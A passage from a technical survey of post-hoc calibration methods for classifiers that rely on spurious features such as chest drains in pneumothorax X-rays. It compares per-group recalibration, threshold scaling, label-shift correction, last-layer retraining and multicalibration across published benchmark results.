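Correcting each group separately can remove a shortcut's average effect if the model's scores still distinguish positives from negatives within each group. In a 2026 study of pneumothorax classifiers, this correction raised AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on X-rays that contradict the shortcut, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on X-rays that agree with it. The analyst has to know or predict the group of every new case. The correction doesn't change how cases are ranked within each group, and improving that ranking requires retraining at least part of the model.

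### Why two calibrators can do more than one

In the two-feature example, the model's log-odds are the sum of two terms. The sign of a collapsed lung contributes ln 3 if present and −ln 3 if absent, and the drain likewise contributes ln 9 or −ln 9. Subtracting ln 9 from the log-odds of every patient with a drain, and adding ln 9 for everyone else, leaves only the sign's term. The corrected model gives a probability of 0.75 to patients with the sign and 0.25 to the rest, so it is right 75% of the time at every hospital.

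No single increasing calibrator can do this. A patient with only a drain has log-odds of ln 3 but should have −ln 3, and a patient with only the sign has −ln 3 but should have ln 3, so the correction has to reverse their order. Two calibrators, one for each group, can do so even if both are increasing. They can also separate the two patients when their scores are equal, as they would be if the drain had matched the label in only 75% of training cases, by shifting the scores by ln 3 in opposite directions.

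The size of the shift depends on the prevalence of illness in each group. In the training data, 90% of patients with a drain are ill and 10% of the rest are, which gives odds of 9 and 1/9. Subtracting ln 9 for patients with a drain and adding it for the rest is the usual prior correction, applied to each group separately with a target prevalence of 50%. An analyst who knows the new prevalence in each group can use that as the target instead. The table compares the accuracy of the two corrections.

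| Drain is right | Unadjusted | Every group corrected to 50% | Each group corrected to its new prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | 90% |

Correcting every group to 50% needs no data from the new hospital, but it discards the drain's information even where it is still useful. In every row, correcting to the new prevalence gives the best accuracy possible from the two features, but someone has to measure or estimate that prevalence.

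### Prevalence-equalised recalibration

Kina and Petersen apply the same target prevalence to every group. If π_g is the prevalence in group g and π* is the target, a calibrated score r becomes

r′ = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − r)]

In the two-feature example, r = 0.75, π_g = 0.9 and π* = 0.5 for a patient with only a drain, so r′ = 0.417 / (0.417 + 1.25) = 0.25.

The formula requires scores that are calibrated within each group. Kina and Petersen fit a separate beta calibrator for each group on the validation data, weighting the cases so that the ill and the healthy count equally. This calibrates the scores and equalises the prevalence in one step. Changing π* moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so it changes the probabilities but not the AUROC. A hospital that wants to act on the probabilities must therefore set π* to its own prevalence.

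They tested the method on CheXpert and on SIIM-ACR, another collection of chest X-rays. Few CheXpert images have drain labels, so they trained a classifier to detect drains and kept only its most confident predictions, discarding roughly the middle 80%. In the training and validation data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and 75% of patients without a pneumothorax had no drain. The test sets contained equal numbers of all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain status.

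The table shows two AUROCs, averaged over ten training runs on CheXpert. The aligned AUROC measures how often an ill patient with a drain scores higher than a healthy patient without one. The misaligned AUROC measures how often an ill patient without a drain scores higher than a healthy patient with one. The DenseNet was fine-tuned in full. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are medical foundation models that were kept frozen, with only a small classifier, or "head", trained on top.

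| Model | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Kina and Petersen write that recalibration raises both of the DenseNet's AUROCs to 0.73, but the aligned one fell by 0.27 to reach that value. Some fall is expected, because the original score got much of its aligned performance from the drain. The average of the two AUROCs still rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and their harmonic mean rose from 0.37 to 0.73. Kina and Petersen use the harmonic mean as their main measure because it penalises a gain in one AUROC at the other's expense.

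They also propose a training penalty that pushes the groups' average scores together, separately for ill and healthy patients. On the DenseNet, the penalty beat the other training-time methods they tried, but recalibrating an ordinary model did better still.

For both foundation models, the misaligned AUROC ended well above the aligned one, which suggests that the correction went too far. If it had only removed the drain's effect, the two would be about equal, as they are for the DenseNet. Recalibration also widened the gap in the foundation models trained with the penalty. For MedSigLIP, the aligned AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.58 and the misaligned AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91. A calibrator that suited the test data should have narrowed that gap, so the validation and test images probably differed in more than the mix of the four combinations.

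Each test set had only 100 images, 25 of each combination. At that size, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07 from the choice of test images alone, which the spread over ten training runs doesn't include. The DenseNet's gain on misaligned cases is much larger than this standard error, but many of the differences between mitigation methods are not.

### Is the classification head the bottleneck?

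Kina and Petersen conclude that the shortcut degrades the classification head and not the network's features. Their results support part of this. If the DenseNet's score had depended only on the drain, every patient in a group would have had the same score. Recalibration could then have ranked one group above the other, but raising one AUROC would have lowered the other by the same amount, so they could not both have exceeded 0.5. Both reached 0.73, so the score must have contained diagnostic information, hidden by a large offset between the groups.

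The frozen models are better evidence than the DenseNet that the head can cause this offset. Their encoders did not change during training on the biased data, so only the head could have learned to combine the drain with the disease. The DenseNet's encoder and head trained together, so changing the final score can't show which of them produced the offset.

The results don't show that the DenseNet's features are as good as they would have been without the shortcut. Testing this would require comparing it with the same network trained on data in which drains and disease were unrelated. The two AUROCs also compare only patients from different groups. A calibrator that is increasing within each group can change those comparisons, but it can't help distinguish ill from healthy patients among those without a drain, who most need a diagnosis.

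The method also requires a drain label for every new patient. If the label is wrong, the correction strengthens the shortcut instead of removing it. In the two-feature example, a healthy patient with only a drain should get a probability of 0.25, but if the hospital records no drain, the patient gets 0.96. If 10% of the labels were wrong at a hospital where drains carry no information, accuracy would fall only from 75% to 72.5%, but every mislabelled patient would get a probability of at least 0.96 or at most 0.04.

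### Moving the threshold for each class

A correction can repair some of the harm from a shortcut even when the group of a new case is unknown. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply each class's probability by a fixed factor and predict the class with the largest product. They choose the factors that give the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

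With two classes, this is the same as moving the decision threshold. If the factors are s_0 and s_1, the model predicts class 1 when s_1 p > s_0 (1 − p), which means

p > s_0 / (s_0 + s_1)

Multiplying the probability of class 1 by s_1 = 9 and that of class 0 by s_0 = 1 lowers the threshold for predicting class 1 from 0.5 to 0.1. This scaling adds ln(s_1 / s_0) to every logit, so it is Platt scaling with a slope of 1. Platt scaling can therefore change predictions through its intercept, although Seo and Han describe it as unsuitable for the task because it doesn't change them.

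The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Each group is a combination of label and spurious feature. Group DRO trains the model to minimise the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for the training data.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.5% | 76.3% |
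| Training with rarer classes weighted more | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| Standard training, one factor per class | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Standard training, separate factors per cluster | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Standard training, separate factors per predicted attribute | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 88.0% |

Much of the improvement on CelebA comes from correcting for class imbalance. Blond hair is the rarer class. Weighting the classes equally in training, without using gender, achieves about three-quarters of the gain from class-specific scaling. Applying the scaling to the reweighted model gives 82.7%, almost the same as applying it to the standard model. Seo and Han conclude that class reweighting mainly gives one point on a trade-off, while scaling can produce a range of points after training.

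*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) reports group accuracies that help explain why the same correction has less effect on Waterbirds. The standard CelebA model was right for at least 96% of people without blond hair, 86% of blond women and only 40% of blond men. The two groups with the lowest accuracy were both in the blond class, so lowering that class's threshold helps both. On Waterbirds, the two lowest groups were in opposite classes, with accuracies of 81% for waterbirds on land and 90% for landbirds on water, so a threshold that catches more waterbirds on land also misclassifies more landbirds on water.

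In the two-feature example, no single threshold raises worst-group accuracy above zero. Every healthy patient with a drain scores at least 0.75, and every ill patient without one scores at most 0.25. A threshold low enough to classify any of these ill patients correctly misclassifies every healthy patient with a drain. Using separate thresholds for patients with and without a drain gives 75% accuracy in all four groups.

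Seo and Han test two ways of choosing separate thresholds when new cases have no group labels. One sorts images into 20 clusters by their features and chooses factors for each cluster. The other trains a small classifier to predict the spurious attribute and chooses factors for each predicted value. The second method matched Group DRO on both datasets. On CelebA, a classifier trained with gender labels for 0.1% of the training images predicted gender with 92.6% accuracy, and worst-group accuracy was still 88.4%. Spurious features are often easy to recognise, so the need for a group label is less of an obstacle than it first appears.

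These gains come with a drop in average accuracy. Scaling with one factor per class, chosen to maximise worst-group accuracy, reduced average accuracy on CelebA from 95.5% to about 92%. Group DRO's average accuracy was 93.2%. The scaling also needs enough labelled validation cases from the smallest group. With only 1% of the CelebA validation set, worst-group accuracy averaged 79% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

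### Choosing how large a shift to guard against

Worst-group accuracy measures performance under only the most extreme change in class or group frequencies. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) choose class factors for the worst mixture within a set distance δ of a target mixture. The aim is the best average performance on the target mixture when δ = 0, and it approaches the best performance on the worst class as δ grows. The same trained model works for any δ because only the factors change.

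Their method, DROPS, finds the factors by repeating two steps on labelled validation data. It gives more weight to the classes with the highest loss, subject to the limit δ, and then multiplies each class's probability by its new weight divided by its training frequency. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as its rarest, DROPS raised accuracy on the worst class from 36% to 72%.

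When the data contain a spurious feature, the results resemble Seo and Han's. A single factor raised worst-group accuracy from 45% to 79% on CelebA, but only from 71% to 77% on Waterbirds. Wei and colleagues also describe a version with separate factors for each value of the attribute, for use when the attribute is known at test time. The type of device that took an image is one such attribute.

They prove that the method's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a sampling error plus a term proportional to the average distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. They describe the second term as a measure of calibration, but it is stricter than calibration as defined here. Recalibration can reduce this term but can't remove the part due to grouping loss.

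### Estimating how the shortcut has changed

A correction to the new prevalence of each group can use a shortcut where it still helps and reverse it where its link to the label has reversed. Sun and colleagues estimate the necessary frequencies from unlabelled target data. They train a model to predict the label y and the spurious feature z together, so a two-class task with a binary feature has four combined classes. They then apply the usual label-shift method to those four classes:

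1. Calibrate the four-class probabilities on source data, using a temperature and an intercept for each class.
2. Use EM to estimate how common each combination of y and z is in the target data.
3. Apply the prior correction to the four probabilities.
4. Add up the probabilities over z to get the probability of each label.

In the two-feature example, ill patients with a drain fall from 45% of the source data to 25% at the new hospital, and healthy patients with a drain rise from 5% to 25%. For a patient with only a drain, the correction multiplies the probability of illness, 0.75, by 0.25 / 0.45 and the probability of health, 0.25, by 0.25 / 0.05. After rescaling, the probability of illness is 0.25, the correct value.

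Ordinary EM missed this change. The joint version can detect it because the sign is present in 70% of source patients with a drain but only 50% of those at the new hospital. If the sign is as common as before among the ill and among the healthy, a smaller share of patients with a drain must be ill at the new hospital.

The method assumes that inputs with the same label and the same spurious feature look the same in both distributions. A new scanner would violate this assumption, as would a change in another spurious feature that z doesn't include. Adding features to z makes the assumption more plausible, but it also multiplies the number of combinations to estimate and requires more labels in training.

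Sun and colleagues tested the method on X-rays from CheXpert, with fluid around the lung as the label and the patient's sex as the spurious feature. They trained on data where the two were strongly correlated and tested on 21 mixtures, ranging from a strong correlation to its reverse. The standard model's AUROC fell steadily as the correlation changed, while the AUROC of models trained to ignore sex stayed about level. The adapted model did at least as well as those models on every mixture, and better when sex was informative in either direction.

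Without the calibration step, AUROC was lower and varied more between runs. The gap between the adapted model and one that used the true frequencies also widened, which suggests that calibration matters mainly for estimating the frequencies. In the earlier hospital example, overconfident scores also made EM's frequency estimates wrong.

The method improves average accuracy most when group frequencies differ between the training and test sets. On Waterbirds, where mismatched backgrounds are more common in the test set, the adapted model averaged 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for standard training. Standard training did slightly better on CelebA, where group frequencies barely change (95.9% against 95.6%), and also did better on a set of online comments (88.0% against 85.0%).

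A correction that improves average performance can worsen performance on a rare group. On CelebA, a version that treated all four combinations of sex and hair color as equally common was right for 85% of blond men. Adapting it to the test frequencies reduced this to 51%. Blond men are rare in the test data, so the correction treats being male as evidence against blond hair, which helps average accuracy. A decision-maker may also be forbidden to use a spurious feature such as sex.

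The method is also not entirely post-hoc, because Sun and colleagues adjust the training loss to remove the advantage of common combinations. They do this because a model that has overfitted to a shortcut may not learn the features needed to adapt it, even if it is well calibrated. Kina and Petersen's results show that ordinary training can leave enough diagnostic information for a useful correction, but it may not do so on another task.

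### Relearning the shortcut from a stable prediction

The methods so far require labels for the spurious feature at some stage. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that doesn't. It starts with a classifier that uses only stable features, which have the same relationship with the label in every domain. It then uses this classifier's predictions on unlabelled target data to learn how the unstable features relate to the label in the target domain.

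It first gives each target case a pseudo-label Ŷ, which is positive with the probability that the stable classifier assigns. It then trains a second classifier to predict Ŷ from the unstable features U. The pseudo-labels contain errors, so the method corrects the second classifier's output:

Pr(Y = 1 | U) = [Pr(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε_0 − 1] / (ε_0 + ε_1 − 1)

Here ε_0 and ε_1 are the shares of truly negative and truly positive cases whose pseudo-labels are correct. The method estimates both from the stable classifier's probabilities. Finally, it adds the log-odds from the stable and unstable classifiers and subtracts the log-odds of the overall prevalence to avoid counting prevalence twice.

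Suppose the stable classifier uses only the sign, giving probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, on the ward where only 10% of patients with a drain are ill. A pseudo-label is correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Among patients with a drain, 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 40% get a positive pseudo-label. The correction then estimates their illness rate as (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.10, which shows, without using any labels from the ward, that a drain now indicates health. Combining the drain with the sign gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the stable classifier.

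The stable classifier must be calibrated for this to work. If it gave 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.75 and 0.25, the estimated accuracy of the pseudo-labels would be 0.905, and the formula would give 28% as the share of ill patients with a drain. The method would then give too much weight to the sign and too little to the drain, so its predictions would always follow the sign and its accuracy would be 75% instead of 90%. Eastwood and colleagues therefore calibrate the stable classifier after training, for example with temperature scaling. Removing this step made adaptation worse in their tests on coloured digits.

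They prove that the method approaches the best possible classifier as the amount of unlabelled data grows, if three conditions hold. The stable features must keep the same relationship to the label, they must carry some information about the label in the new domain, and they must be independent of the unstable features among cases with the same label. The stable classifier can be weak, but a weaker one requires more data.

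One of their synthetic tests closely matches the two-feature example. The stable feature is right 75% of the time, while the unstable one is right 95% and 70% of the time in two training domains but only 10% in the test domain. In the test domain, standard training reached 9.9% accuracy, a method that learns stable features reached 74.9%, and their method reached 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. Their method also reached 88.6% in a test that violated the independence condition, so that condition may be stronger than necessary.

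The gains on real images were smaller. On a dataset that shifts from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches, accuracy was 65.4% with standard training, 69.7% with Eastwood and colleagues' stable classifier and 71.8% after adaptation. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, all the methods performed similarly once well tuned. Eastwood and colleagues say that obtaining a stable and calibrated classifier is perhaps the greatest difficulty in practice.

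### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, changes more of the model than any calibrator. It keeps the feature extractor from standard training and fits a new final layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. A calibrator for each group receives only one score and the group label. The new layer receives all of the network's features, so it can give less weight to the drain and more to the signs of disease, which can improve the ranking within a group. The retrained model also needs no group label for new cases.

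In Wei and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 71% to 92%, compared with 77% for class-specific scaling and 90% for Group DRO. Scaling the retrained model's outputs made no difference. But on CheXpert, Kina and Petersen found that retraining the DenseNet's last layer did worse than recalibration. The harmonic mean of the two AUROCs was 0.56 with retraining, 0.62 with both methods, and 0.73 with recalibration alone. One possible reason is the small validation set of 577 images, since a new layer has many more parameters to fit than two beta calibrators.

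Last-layer retraining can help even when the held-out data seem to have the same imbalance as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the reason was neural collapse, in which a network's features for all training examples of a class converge to a single point. If so, the majority groups would dominate that point and bias the final layer, and retraining on held-out examples, whose features had not collapsed, would correct the bias. But in tests on four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, collapse either didn't occur or occurred only after the usual length of training.

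Their experiments support better group balance in the held-out data as the explanation. Retraining the last layer on data with the same group balance as the training set did not improve on standard training, while retraining it on better-balanced data substantially improved worst-group accuracy. When last-layer retraining and standard training used the same amount of data with the same group balance, their worst-group accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on a set of online comments.

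Two variants that retrain the layer without group labels improved group balance indirectly. One balances the classes, which also changes the mix of groups. The other gives more weight to held-out examples where the original model assigned the correct class a low probability. If that model relies on a shortcut, many of these examples come from groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

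## Does calibration across several environments make a classifier robust?

Calibration across several environments, such as hospitals, is evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on a spurious feature. If it did, and the feature's link to the label varied, the same score would correspond to different label frequencies in different environments. In one idealised setting, such calibration is proof, but only with more than twice as many environments as spurious features. Methods based on this idea have raised accuracy in new environments, for example from 33% to 44% in the worst region of a satellite dataset. A related property, multicalibration, can keep a classifier calibrated when the mix of inputs changes. Many trained networks are already nearly multicalibrated, so enforcing multicalibration after training often adds little.

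### The same score at two hospitals

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) consider patients to whom a classifier gives a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier may be using an unstable feature. If each hospital supplies half of these patients, the two errors cancel in the pooled data.

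They call a classifier f invariant if the frequency of positives at each score s is the same in every environment e:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s, E = e) = P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s, E = e′) for all e and e′

They prove that invariance and calibration in every environment are the same property, up to a recalibration. If a classifier is calibrated at both hospitals, the frequency of illness at each score equals the score, so it is the same at both hospitals and the classifier is invariant. Conversely, if 85% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill at both hospitals, a single calibrator can map 0.9 to 0.85. Recalibrating this way never raises the mean squared error at either hospital, because the observed frequency at each score is the forecast with the lowest squared error. If the frequencies are 85% at one hospital and 95% at the other, no function of the score can match both.

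Calibration also carries over to any new distribution that is a weighted sum of the known ones, even if some weights are negative. At each score, the average of label minus score is zero in every known environment, so it is zero in the weighted sum too. Suppose the chest drain in the two-feature example predicts the label correctly 90% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another, and nothing else differs. If it is correct only 10% of the time at a third hospital, that hospital's distribution is −7 times the first plus 8 times the second. Any classifier calibrated at the first two hospitals is therefore also calibrated at the third, even though the drain usually indicates the wrong label there.

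### How many environments it takes

Real environments can differ in more ways than the strength of one binary feature. Wald and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose features are normally distributed within each class. For each class, the stable features have the same distribution in every environment, but the mean and covariance of the spurious features vary. The share of positive cases is the same in all environments. If the classifier is calibrated in more than 2d environments in "general position", where d is the number of spurious features, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero.

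The case of one stable and one spurious feature shows why. Suppose half the patients are ill, and the stable feature has a mean of +1 for the ill and −1 for the healthy, with a variance of 1. In environment i, the spurious feature has means of +μ_i and −μ_i and a variance of σ_i². A classifier with weights a and b on the two features produces a score z with means of ±m_i and a variance of v_i, where

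m_i = a + bμ_i and v_i = a² + b²σ_i²

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of illness at score z are 2z · m_i / v_i. For a single calibrator to work everywhere, m_i / v_i must be the same in every environment. Rescaling the weights so that this ratio is 1 gives, when b isn't zero,

μ_i = bσ_i² + (a² − a) / b

The points (σ_i², μ_i), one for each environment, must therefore all lie on one line with slope b. Two environments can easily satisfy this, but a third usually won't. General position rules out the exceptions, such as three points that happen to line up. Wald and colleagues prove that such exceptions have probability zero if the environments vary freely.

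A classifier can be calibrated in two environments and still rely on a spurious feature. Suppose the spurious feature has μ = 3 and σ² = 2 at one hospital, and μ = 2 and σ² = 1 at another. The weights a ≈ 1.62 and b = 1 then give a classifier that is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, with accuracies of 98% and 97%. At a third hospital, where μ = −2 and σ² = 1, its accuracy falls to 42%. A classifier that used only the stable feature would have 84% accuracy at all three.

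The number of environments needed grows with the number of spurious features. Twenty spurious features would require more than 40 environments, though 22 can be enough if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable within each environment. Wald and colleagues tested classifiers on datasets that included one with only two training environments and another with four. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and exact calibration, and they describe it as motivation for their methods, not a full justification.

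### Passing without being useful, failing without a shortcut

A classifier that ignores its input can pass the test if every hospital has the same base rate, so Wald and colleagues require accuracy as well as calibration. The test also can't detect a shortcut that works equally well in every environment in the data. If every hospital uses drains in the same way, a model that relies on drains will have the same calibration everywhere.

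A model that uses no shortcut can still be miscalibrated in some environments if base rates differ. Suppose a visible sign of a collapsed lung triples the odds of illness at every hospital. Patients with the sign then have a 75% probability of illness at a hospital where half of all patients are ill, but only 25% at one where a tenth are. A model that uses only this sign can't be calibrated at both hospitals.

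Wald and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the environment has no direct effect on the label. Base rates may still differ between environments if the model's inputs include the cause of the difference. For example, lung cancer may be more common at one hospital because more of its patients smoke, and a model that uses smoking history can remain calibrated at both. When the cause is unknown, an analyst can weight the data so that the ill and the healthy have equal total weight at each hospital before comparing calibration. This removes the false alarm if, within each of the two groups, the sign is equally common at both hospitals.

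### Three ways to use calibration across environments

Wald and colleagues' simplest method is to select among models that are already trained. The analyst recalibrates each model, discards those whose validation accuracy is below a chosen minimum, and picks the one with the lowest average ECE across environments. Recalibration comes first because a stable model can have badly scaled probabilities that a calibrator would fix.

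They tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious feature. The shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The model with the highest validation accuracy was 85% accurate in the training environments and 11% accurate in the test environment. Choosing by average ECE among models that met a minimum accuracy gave 65% in the test environment when the minimum was below 75%. When the minimum was above 75%, test accuracy fell sharply, because a model can exceed 75% only by using colour. On real data, an analyst wouldn't know where to set this minimum.

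The second tool is a version of isotonic regression for several environments. It chooses the non-decreasing function g that minimises the squared error in the worst environment, instead of the average over the pooled data:

max over e of (1 / N_e) Σ_i (g(s_i) − y_i)²

where N_e is the number of cases in environment e, and the sum is over those cases.

They intend this to limit the worst calibration error, but squared error also depends on how predictable the labels are. Suppose the calibrator must assign one probability to all patients with a score of 0.9. A probability of 0.90 would be off by 5 points at each hospital. The worst-case method instead chooses 0.85, which is exact at the first hospital but off by 10 points at the second. It does so because outcomes at the first hospital are less predictable, which makes the squared error higher there with either choice.

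The third tool adds a calibration penalty to the training loss. For each environment, with m cases, the penalty is

(1 / m²) Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) k(r_i, r_j)

Here r_i is the model's confidence in prediction i, c_i is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not, and k is larger when the two confidences are closer. If the model is overconfident at some level of confidence, the errors c − r there add up to a negative number, and the products of pairs of errors add up to a positive penalty. If the model is calibrated, the errors cancel. Wald and colleagues add the penalties of all the environments and call the sum CLOvE. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the model is calibrated in every environment.

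### Results on new regions and hospitals

The table shows accuracy, averaged over four runs, for models first trained in the standard way. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and its figures are for the worst of five regions in later years. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from four hospitals, with a fifth for testing. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and its environments are the demographic groups they mention.

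| Dataset | Original model | Pooled isotonic regression | Worst-case isotonic regression | CLOvE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The CivilComments figures are harder to interpret, because Wald and colleagues call them average group accuracy in one place and worst-case performance in another.

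Most of the gain on CivilComments came from ordinary pooled recalibration, which does not use the environments. On Camelyon17, the worst-case version did no better than the pooled one. The original model's accuracy there also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with 5 when the penalty was used. FMoW gives the clearest evidence that using the environments helps.

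With two classes, isotonic regression changes accuracy by moving some scores across 0.5, even though it never reverses the order of two scores. If 60% of the validation slides with a score of 0.3 contain a tumour, the calibrator maps 0.3 to 0.6, and the model then predicts a tumour for those slides. This has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold, much like Seo and Han's class-specific scaling. With 62 classes, recalibrating each class's probability separately can also change which class has the highest probability. These accuracy gains therefore don't show that the model has stopped using a shortcut.

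The penalty can change the ranking, because Wald and colleagues used it to train a small new network on the original model's features. They trained this network on validation data the original model had not seen, including 15,000 slide images from each of the four Camelyon17 hospitals. They did not compare it with a similar network trained on the same data without the penalty. Retraining the last layer with an ordinary loss can improve robustness, so part of the improvement may come from the new layers and the extra labels.

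### Later tests

In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE*, Liu (2022) tested two of these tools on artificial data similar to the data in the theorem. Across 200 datasets, each with four training and four test environments, pooled isotonic regression raised accuracy in the test environments by 3.2 points for logistic regression and 1.5 points for a neural network. It made no significant difference for decision trees, random forests or naive Bayes.

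Average ECE did better as a way to choose models. On each of three datasets, Liu trained 400 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy in new environments had a correlation of −0.84, −0.64 and −0.70 with average ECE, but only 0.31 to 0.37 with validation accuracy. The datasets had 7 to 10 training environments, fewer than the theorem requires for their 4 to 7 spurious features. Average ECE can therefore help choose models even when it can't guarantee that a model ignores every spurious feature.

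In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested the CLOvE penalty on real data, with mixed results. On ACSIncome, where the task is to predict people's incomes and the environments are occupations, the penalty reduced the error from 0.487 to 0.455. On PovertyMap, where the task is to estimate wealth from satellite images of unseen countries, the correlation between predictions and true values, taken as the lower of the urban and rural correlations, was 0.46 with the penalty and 0.48 with standard training.

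These results come from models tuned on validation data from the training environments. When Wu and colleagues tuned both methods on target data instead, the penalty did slightly better on PovertyMap (0.51 against 0.49), but its advantage on ACSIncome almost disappeared (0.450 against 0.452). They point out that the best weight for the penalty depends on the shift, which an analyst usually can't know in advance. The PovertyMap differences are well within the reported uncertainty.

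### Multicalibration and unseen populations

Calibration in every environment requires data that are already divided into environments. Multicalibration instead uses groups defined by the inputs, which can overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination. A model f is multicalibrated for a family of functions H if, for every h in H,

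E[h(X) · (Y − f(X)) | f(X)] = 0

If h(X) is 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else, the condition requires calibration among patients over 70. If h is always 1, the condition is ordinary calibration. h can also take other values, so that some patients count more than others.

The usual algorithm finds a violation, corrects it and repeats. Suppose 45% of patients over 70 with a score of 0.30 are ill. The algorithm adds 0.15 to their scores, which lowers their mean squared error by 0.15² = 0.0225. If every correction is at least this large and applies to at least 1% of patients, the overall mean squared error falls by at least 0.000225 each time. This error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must stop. Unlike the region-by-region correction for decisions, the algorithm can handle overlapping groups.

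Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that multicalibration can prepare a model for populations it has never seen. Their argument uses the importance weight w(x) = Q(x) / P(x) from the section on covariate shift. If the probability of each label given the input stays the same, then

E_Q[Y − f(X)] = E_P[w(X) · (Y − f(X))]

The left side is the model's average error in the target population. The right side is an average over the source population, and multicalibration makes it zero if w is one of the functions in H. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which function in H is w, so one model can work for many target populations. Ordinary importance weighting requires estimating a new w for each one.

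In the earlier clinic example, a score of 0.7 covered equal numbers of patients with true risks of 0.9 and 0.5. A multicalibrated model whose family included these two groups would have to give them scores of 0.9 and 0.5. When the lower-risk group grows to 80% of these patients, the average prediction falls to 0.58, which matches their average true risk.

Kim and colleagues' main result is that a multicalibrated model can estimate an average in a new population, such as the share of patients who are ill at a new hospital, nearly as well as the best importance weights in a chosen class. Both estimates can be poor if no weights in that class describe the shift well. This result requires only a weaker condition than multicalibration, that the model's errors average to zero in each group but not necessarily at each score. With full multicalibration, the model is also calibrated at each score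 in the target population if H contains w. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates on unseen populations, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over.

None of these results protects against a shortcut whose link to the label changes. The model in the two-feature example outputs the true probability for every kind of patient in the training data. It is therefore multicalibrated for every group the two features can define, but it still loses calibration at the new hospital.

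### Extending multicalibration to changes in the label

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to such changes by letting h depend on the label as well as the input. They choose

h(x, y) = p_e(x, y) / p(x, y)

where p_e is the density in environment e and p is the density in the pooled data. Weighting the pooled data by h makes them match environment e, so the condition requires calibration in that environment. Wu and colleagues prove that multicalibration for these functions is equivalent to invariance, and that the equivalence holds approximately when either property does.

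They also prove that if the model's multicalibration error is at most α for a family that includes the right weights for a target distribution, no function of its score can lower its squared error there by more than 2√α. For α = 0.0001, the limit is 0.02. The bound does not restrict how much better a different model could do, so a model that ignores its input can still satisfy it.

This kind of robustness can reduce accuracy. The true probabilities are multicalibrated for any groups defined by inputs, so ordinary multicalibration never conflicts with accuracy on source data. This guarantee does not extend to groups that depend on the label. For example, to be calibrated among ill patients alone, a model would have to give every one of them a score of 1, which is impossible if some healthy patients look the same. A larger family of functions protects against more shifts, but fewer models satisfy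 the condition, and those models may have to give up useful features.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MC-PseudoLabel, starts from a trained model and repeats three steps:

1. Sort the training cases into sets with the same rounded score.
2. In each set, fit a linear regression that predicts the label from the functions h. The fitted values become pseudo-labels.
3. Retrain the model to predict the pseudo-labels from the inputs alone.

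They call this post-processing, but the third step changes the model's parameters, so the method is not post-hoc recalibration in the usual sense. With models tuned on the training environments, the method reduced the error on ACSIncome from 0.487 to 0.428. A model trained on target data reached 0.332, so the method closed about 40% of the gap. On PovertyMap, the correlation rose only from 0.48 to 0.50, compared with 0.71 for a model trained on target data. They tested only models that predict numerical values, so their results provide no direct evidence about classifiers.

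### When multicalibration post-processing adds little

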